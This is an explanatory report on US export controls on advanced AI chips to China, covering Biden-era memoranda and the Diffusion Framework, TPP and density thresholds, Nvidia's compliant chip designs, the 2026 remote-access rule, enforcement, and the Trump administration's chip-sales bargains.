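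The written justification for the October 2022 export controls was the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reports that some allies found this incomplete as a reason for such a sharp break with 25 years of trade and technology policy. CSIS thinks officials had a larger reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI, which they mostly kept out of public view. This would have made allies harder to persuade, because a government that hears only about weapons has reason to ask why its companies should stop selling machines that mostly make chips for civilian customers.

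The costs also fell unevenly, because a Dutch restriction takes sales from a Dutch company but mainly protects the lead of American AI developers. The Netherlands also restricted its DUV machines only in stages, so Chinese chipmakers had time to buy them before the coalition that the strategy needed was in place.

### AI leadership beside AI safety

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which applied the strategy to frontier models. Its three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe and secure AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international rules for it. CSIS calls it the fullest account up to then of American national security policy on AI. It also gave allies the reason for the chip controls, which the 2022 documents had not done.

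To keep the US lead, Biden made bringing in foreign AI specialists a national security priority, told intelligence agencies to help protect the industry from spies, and ordered officials to speed up permits for data centres and power plants. Sullivan said AI might need tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power within a few years. US power plants could then produce about 1,250 gigawatts in total. As CSIS points out, the White House could only "coordinate" much of this work, because Congress and the states controlled most of the money and the permits.

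The safety provisions centred on the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department. Within 180 days it was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The Department of Energy would test for nuclear risks, in classified facilities, within 30 days of receiving a model.

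Officials argued that safety and US technological leadership supported each other. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said that "uncertainty breeds caution" because soldiers and analysts who do not trust a system are slow to use it. He compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. CSIS adds that clear rules also reassure civil servants who fear breaking a regulation they have never heard of. The memorandum also argued that losing the technological edge would erode safety and human rights around the world.

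The railway argument works best for adoption. If a test finds a fault, the Pentagon knows what to fix before it relies on the model. Testing is less help to a developer who has a Chinese competitor close behind and learns that its model, the most capable in the world, might help someone make a weapon. Delaying the release would be safer but would give up some of the lead. Biden left that decision to the companies, since the institute's tests were voluntary and it could only recommend changes.

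The memorandum does not mention China by name, but Biden ordered the State Department to write a strategy for international AI rules within 120 days, including guidance on dealing with competitors. A companion document barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from presidential decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, a subject that CSIS thinks American officials had probably raised with China in Geneva that May. The State Department's deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after his departure, as the American Institute of Physics noted.

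### The Diffusion Framework

In the same speech, Sullivan used the phrase "protect and promote" to preview a plan for AI's spread around the world. BIS published the plan on 13 January 2025 as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was the administration's fullest attempt to combine investment, alliances and controls in one set of rules.

The framework grew out of a deal with the Emirati firm G42. In 2023 BIS had extended its chip controls to several countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates, because officials feared that Chinese companies would rent chips abroad or buy them through shell companies. G42 wanted Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, it sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and Washington granted licences. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern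 AI’s Global Spread*, explains that officials liked the outcome but could not repeat the process country by country. The framework was meant to offer other countries a similar bargain on standard terms.

It divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
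| Two | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap of about 50,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, per country through 2027 |
| Three | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, its measure of a chip's power. By the conversion in Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, each country in the second tier could have 49,901 H100s, worth roughly $1.25 billion. This was a total for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several ways for buyers to get more:

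- An order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.
- A government could double its country's cap to 100,000 by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.
- A company based in the second tier could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips if it met strict security standards.
- A cloud company based in the first tier could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world.

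American cloud companies with that approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in first-tier countries overall. They could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country, so no single Gulf state could become a second major base for American AI. A company that wanted to put the full remaining quarter in second-tier countries would have had to spread it over at least four.

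These numbers served all three parts of the strategy. Requiring American companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home directed investment to the United States, but Winter-Levy says the rule made sense only if Washington also reformed its energy and permitting policy. The offer of more chips gave other governments a reason to adopt American controls. The caps limited how many spare chips smugglers could divert to China, and Harithas sees them as an admission that BIS could not police every buyer.

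BIS also required companies to get a licence before sending the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, which Winter-Levy says no existing model met. Openly published weights were exempt. Harithas thought this exemption created a perverse incentive, since a country that resented the controls could build on open models, and the leading suppliers of those were Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

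The tiers caused immediate offence. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly backed American policy on Ukraine, but were put in the same group as Yemen. Harithas suggests that Washington chose partners because their export enforcement matched its own, rather than for loyalty alone. He doubts that the other countries would simply turn to China, and thinks some might build a modest AI industry of their own that neither power controlled.

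The caps held a country's allowed computing power constant, so its allowance lost value relative to the frontier, where developers were using several times more compute each year. Harithas also calculated how quickly the caps would shrink when counted in chips. An allowance of 50,000 H100s came to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's coming GB300s. This count overstates the loss, because the 13,000 newer chips would do as much work as the 50,000 H100s.

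Nvidia and Oracle fought the plan, and Oracle called it the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that buyers facing American paperwork would go to Huawei. Officials replied that China could not meet its own demand for AI chips and had few to export. The evidence in January 2025 supported the officials, since Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its advanced chips. But the plan depended on that shortage, and Winter-Levy expected American leverage to weaken as Chinese production grew.

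The rule had support from both parties in Congress and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Strains in the design

American subsidies worried the allies whose help the export controls required. The Progressive Policy Institute (2023) set out the complaint that Biden's economic policy had come close to nationalism and at times seemed indifferent to friends' interests. Sullivan answered that the world needed far more investment in chips and clean energy than anyone was making, so allies should subsidise their industries too. That argument is reasonable for total investment, but very few companies can build a leading chip factory, and each new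 factory goes to a single country. Sullivan recognised the danger of governments bidding against each other, and said the United States was coordinating its chip incentives with Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India.

Export controls also reduce the income that pays for research, as Khan had warned in 2021. How much they reduce it depends on the product. When Nvidia can sell every chip that TSMC can make for it, it can sell the chips barred from China to other customers and lose little research money. A toolmaker that loses Chinese factories as customers may not find replacements. The CHIPS Act could offset some of the loss by encouraging factories in the United States, but its $52 billion was a fixed sum, while the lost sales would recur every year.

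In April 2023 Sullivan described the controls as "a small yard and high fence", narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. He rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and pointed out that trade between the two countries had just set a record. Six months later BIS extended the chip controls to the Middle East, and by January 2025 it was limiting chip sales to most of the world. Harithas counts the better part of a thousand pages of new export rules in 30 months and calls the small yard a "polite fiction". The yard was still small in one sense, since the rules covered few products and left most trade with China alone. Others thought it much too small. In a set of reactions published by Brookings, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass argued that the United States had to separate its economy from China's altogether.

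The yard of restricted technologies grew partly because chips are easy to move and computing power is easy to rent, so each control left a gap that officials then tried to close. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead also encouraged this growth. None of his four questions was about when a control should end. Officials could have asked the third again each year to decide this, since a control costs American companies sales for little benefit once China has a good substitute.

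## How do the rules decide which chips China can use?

American controls on AI chips work mainly through technical limits, and an exporter needs a licence to send China any chip that exceeds them. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the limits, and BIS has responded by changing what it measures.

### October 2022: speed and connections

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. Part of the policy had become public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, with the news that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their high-end AI chips to China. Under the October rule, a chip needed a licence if it could both calculate and exchange data with other chips fast enough.

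The measure of calculating speed is now called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number has). An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which BIS counts as two operations. The limit in 2022 was 4,800. Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, a chip it launched in 2020, gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

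312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was therefore just over the limit. Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. For example, the H100, which followed the A100, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the doubled speeds that datasheets advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

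The limit for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), exactly the A100's speed. Connection speed matters because chips that train a model together have to share their corrections after every batch of data, and slow connections leave them idle.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s, and then with the H800, an H100 with the same limit. Both could calculate as fast as the originals on AI work, and neither needed a licence. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for treating connection speed as a chokepoint when companies could easily get around the limit. It also argues that BIS underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

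The 2022 rule also restricted the supply of tools and American expertise to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. CSIS calls this the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits.

### October 2023: density

Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the chips they were based on, so both now needed a licence. The change took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions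 on Advanced Chips*.

Buyers could also have got around a limit on TPP alone by combining many small chips that were each below 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. Only dies with modern transistors count towards the area. A small, efficient chip has a high density even when its TPP is modest. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.0.

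BIS used the two measures to sort data-centre chips into two groups:

- **Licence required:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Notice required:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The exporter had to tell BIS before a sale to China, and BIS could then demand a licence.

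Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both groups. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. The H20 was therefore 32 points below the 2,400 TPP line and 0.3 below the density line for weaker chips.

These are the results for Nvidia's main chips of the period, based on the company's published specifications:

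| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence |

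By TPP, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. But neither TPP nor density measures memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's internal numbers from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion of these numbers, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so if it serves one user at a time, it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second, compared with about 48 for the H100.

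The H20 therefore has an advantage of roughly a fifth on this part of the work. It loses that advantage when it answers many users at once, because each reading of the model then serves all of them and calculating speed becomes the limit. It is also slow to process a long document before it starts answering. Still, running models was a growing share of AI work, and the H20 was good at part of it.

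In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any other chip with similar memory or connection speeds, now needed a licence. It didn't change the general limits. A few months later the Trump administration agreed to let sales resume.

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Many companies became unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework. BIS (2026) explained in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement predated the framework and was still in force.

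### December 2024 and January 2025: memory and factories

A Chinese company that could not import finished AI chips could try to assemble them from a processor and South Korean memory. In December 2024, BIS set a limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A stack of memory needs a licence if the speed at which it delivers data, divided by its area, is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H20, delivers 819 GB/s from about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS noted that every stack then in production was over the limit.

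BIS applied the limit to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply, which helps explain why Samsung shipped so much HBM to China that month. The limit covered only HBM sold separately. HBM already inside a finished AI chip came under the older tests, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of it.

BIS issued new controls on chipmaking tools at the same time and applied more of its controls to tools made outside the United States. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists 140 additions to the Entity List, including Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean organisations as well as Chinese ones. It also describes exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted controls in line with American ones, so that their governments would decide what their own companies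 could sell.

TSMC had made processor dies for Huawei despite the controls, because a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) can't always tell who is behind an order or what the finished product will do. In January 2025, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below was an AI chip for data centres and needed a licence, until someone showed otherwise.

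When BIS (2026) extended a deadline in the scheme in April 2026, it summarised three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be on an approved list or meet the criteria for an "authorised" designer, or an approved packaging company could vouch for the chip, usually by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the A100's 54 billion.

### January 2026: case-by-case licences

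In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee (Pillsbury, 2026). BIS put this into effect on 15 January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence for these chips, but BIS would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

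A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X comes close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to it. It performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000, and its memory runs at 8,000 GB/s.

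The new TPP line was more than four times as high as the 4,800 line, and the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS attached conditions to make up for this:

- The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- China's total purchases of a product may not exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
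- The buyer may not be a military or weapons user, or give one remote access. The exporter has to list the intended remote customers in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves for China.

Case-by-case review also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This discourages companies from designing another chip for China that falls just below the limits. The half-share condition has the same effect, since a chip with no American sales can't be sold to China at all.

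The condition on foundry capacity is hard to meet if officials read it strictly. TSMC makes H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a wafer of H200s for China could usually have been a wafer of Blackwell chips for an American customer. BIS relies on the exporter's own certification and supporting data, though it can check them. It expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

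The case-by-case policy applies to exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. The presumption of denial remained for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, so the company had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Johor.

### November 2026: remote access

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were not allowed to import. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

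BIS moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which regulates the chips according to who will use them rather than declaring cloud computing an export. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose parent company is. The data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if it later starts providing that much computing power to such companies, even if it had no part in the original sale. Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

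Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips involved. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The limit can apply to several data centres together if a network lets them share work as a single system.

This limit is low compared with what frontier training takes. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the Diffusion Framework's threshold for the most powerful models. The November rule therefore covers many customers who have no prospect of training a frontier model. But a few hundred chips can run a capable model for many users, and BIS listed running advanced models among its concerns. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media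 companies use.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get its chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

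BIS reduced the number of ways foundries can overcome the 2025 presumption. The change affects chip designers that are based, or whose parent companies are based, in countries that need a licence for AI chips, so it reaches beyond China to places such as Singapore. BIS wanted more control over companies that have their chips made in a third country. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Framework, which it had never enforced.

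The parts of the rule have different dates. The last two come from the calendar in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026):

- **19 November 2026:** the rule took effect, three days after BIS released it.
- **21 December 2026:** shipments that were already on their way on 19 November, and that meet certain conditions, have to arrive by this date.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence by this date to continue.

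The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the rule afterwards. Morrison Foerster expects arguments over the 12-million limit and how BIS adds data centres together. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 advice could reasonably object if BIS now treats its past business as a violation.

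Data centres inside the United States are a separate problem because their chips are never exported. A Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill aims to cover foreign use of computers in the United States and would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities more carefully.

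### Why enforcement is hard

Anyone with a datasheet can work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The newer rules also depend on who ultimately owns a customer, what the customer runs and how much computing power it uses, and a customs officer cannot learn any of this by inspecting a server. The customer can also change what it runs years after delivery, without anything crossing a border. The exemption for recommendation systems has the same weakness, because these systems can run on the same chips as a language model.

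BIS therefore relies on companies to investigate one another. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A supplier breaks the remote-access rule only if it had "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by refusing to investigate. But BIS has to show what the supplier knew, and the evidence may be held abroad by a company that earns money from the sale.

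Export-control investigations can take years. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case, which was still open in November 2026. By then, Nvidia had launched a new generation of chips.

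Officials can also hesitate for diplomatic reasons. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a quarrel with China. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though BIS will have to enforce it.

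Large suppliers may do more than investigators to make the rule work, because they have much to lose. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Some of those buyers presumably had no Chinese customers.

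BIS has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or add new licence requirements for chips. Those threats could persuade a government to act, but American agents also need its help to inspect a data centre on its territory, as they did in Singapore.

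## What has the second Trump administration changed?

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with much the same goal as Joe Biden. Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible" over China. Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). He has pursued it differently, above all by bargaining over chip controls that Biden's officials had treated as fixed.

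### Investment at home

On his first day Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Action Plan followed in July. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 measures in it, covering innovation, infrastructure and international policy. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's message to companies was that regulation must not stifle innovation. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, but he exempted laws on child safety. Sullivan had argued that safety testing would speed up the use of AI, whereas Trump's officials mostly saw rules as causing delay.

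On energy, Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and he wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. But the tax law he signed in July 2025 ends tax credits early for new wind and solar farms, even though solar panels with batteries are often the quickest way to add power.

The earlier strategy also relied on research and foreign talent. Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress refused. Biden had made attracting foreign engineers a national security priority. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, a main route for those engineers.

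Trump disliked the CHIPS Act but used its money to buy a stake in Intel, the only American company that makes advanced processors in its own factories. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. It funded the purchase with grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid out, and it gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants. Taxpayers will gain if Intel recovers. But Intel's factories lacked outside customers as well as cash, and a government stake does not bring customers unless officials press other companies to place orders. The government also now regulates the exports of a company it partly owns.

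Trump expected tariffs to partly replace subsidies for chip factories, because foreign chipmakers could avoid the tariffs by building in the United States. In March 2025, while he was threatening to tax imported chips, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. In January 2026, Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Tariffs cost the government nothing, but American buyers pay them. A broad chip tariff would have made data centres more expensive, so when Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips that January, he exempted chips for American data centres. Duties on steel and copper still add to the cost of building them.

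### Allies as customers

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would scrap Biden's Diffusion Framework. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the framework would have burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland and other allies had already complained about their status. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of allowing American chips to be used to train Chinese models. The administration still wanted to keep the best American chips from Chinese developers, but it did not want a standard limit on how many a friendly country could buy.

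The Gulf states gained most. The framework's basic cap for the United Arab Emirates was about 50,000 H100s. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s for the Emirati company G42 alone. That many GB300s are equivalent to about 135,000 H100s by the conversion Harithas uses.

In July 2025 Trump also created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models and cybersecurity, and the Commerce Department oversees the scheme (Digital Watch, *AI export rules tighten as the US opens global opportunities*). A country that buys a whole package will find it harder to switch to Huawei than one that buys only chips, because it will also have trained its staff and built its software around American products. Some governments may stay away for that reason. To reassure them, IFP's *America's AI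 Exports Program*, a set of proposals from a Washington think tank, recommends data centres inside their own borders and confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the company that runs the machines. It also recommends basic security rules for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of compute.

The State Department started Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia signed its first declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Members make a non-binding promise to cooperate and to reduce their dependence on risky suppliers, which in minerals mostly means China. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting but did not sign. Pax Silica may help members find new sources of minerals, but the chip controls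 depend much more on ASML and TSMC, and therefore on the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, than on most of the signatories.

The Action Plan relies more on threats than Biden did to get allies to adopt similar controls. Biden had exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some rules in return for their own controls. Fenwick's *Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Previews Changes to Export Controls* reports that the plan proposes joint controls with key allies, but also suggests using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs (duties on a country because of its trade with another) to pressure governments to comply. According to CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), one purpose is to stop allied companies from taking orders American ones must refuse. The plan also calls for new controls on the parts inside chipmaking tools. In April 2025, Trump had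 announced tariffs of 24% on Japanese goods and 20% on European ones, which made the threat of more tariffs credible but angered the governments whose cooperation he was seeking.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Chip sales to China itself have caused the most argument. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock. In July the administration said it would allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China.

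Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for better American chips. If so, the pressure worked, because in December 2025, some weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The US government's share rose to 25%.

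The government collects this share through a 25% import tariff, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The H200s therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States, where a laboratory tests samples and the tariff applies, before they go on to China. Khawam notes that critics still question whether this is legal. The government also earns money each time officials approve a sale, although they are supposed to judge the sale on security grounds.

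BIS also bargained over other controls. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and in November it suspended the change as part of a trade truce with China. American officials had long insisted that national security controls were not negotiable, and the suspension gave Chinese negotiators good reason to ask for more concessions.

Few H200s have reached China. Sales there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), and Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling as many as its licences allowed. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by December, although it had earned $2.4 billion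 there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

### Should the United States sell?

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when Trump approved the H200 sales, argued that Washington is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. Developers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips have to rewrite much of it to switch, so sales keep China dependent and give the United States something to withhold. On this view, a ban gives Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon customers they could not have won from Nvidia.

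Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a similar case. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market where it could grow and set standards. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology of which Huawei became the largest supplier. Huang also has a commercial interest in China's AI market, which he put at $50 billion in 2025.

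This argument holds only if Nvidia's sales come at Huawei's expense. The evidence would be unsold Ascend chips, or Chinese companies and officials investing less in new chip factories. Neither is likely while Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, because a company short of compute will buy H200s as well as Ascends. Beijing can also protect Huawei's market without American help. Khawam reports that Beijing has made some companies buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

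Sacks's claim about leverage needs different evidence. It depends on China being willing to give something up to keep its supply of American chips, and on Washington being willing to cut that supply after American companies had come to rely on the income. Chinese officials lobbied hard for better chips while Biden was president, which gives some support to the first condition. The rare-earth deal is evidence against the claim, because the United States relaxed a chip control to get something it needed.

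Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. He had earlier compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He also has a commercial interest in blocking them, because Chinese companies would use the chips to compete with his. Amodei and many members of Congress think chips are the main US advantage. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls the shortage of advanced chips the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of leading the world within five years, mainly because of the compute shortage.

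Khawam calculates that the half-share condition in the January rule would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or the equivalent, about twice what he says Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

Opponents of the sales have to show that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back more than a shortage of money, talent or ideas. Chinese scientists' remarks support this, though scientists who want more chips have a reason to complain about the shortage. Opponents also have to show that a ban would keep the chips out. If Chinese companies can smuggle or rent most of what they need, a ban costs Nvidia revenue and achieves little. Finally, the ban has to delay Chinese developers long enough to matter, which depends on how quickly Chinese chip factories improve.

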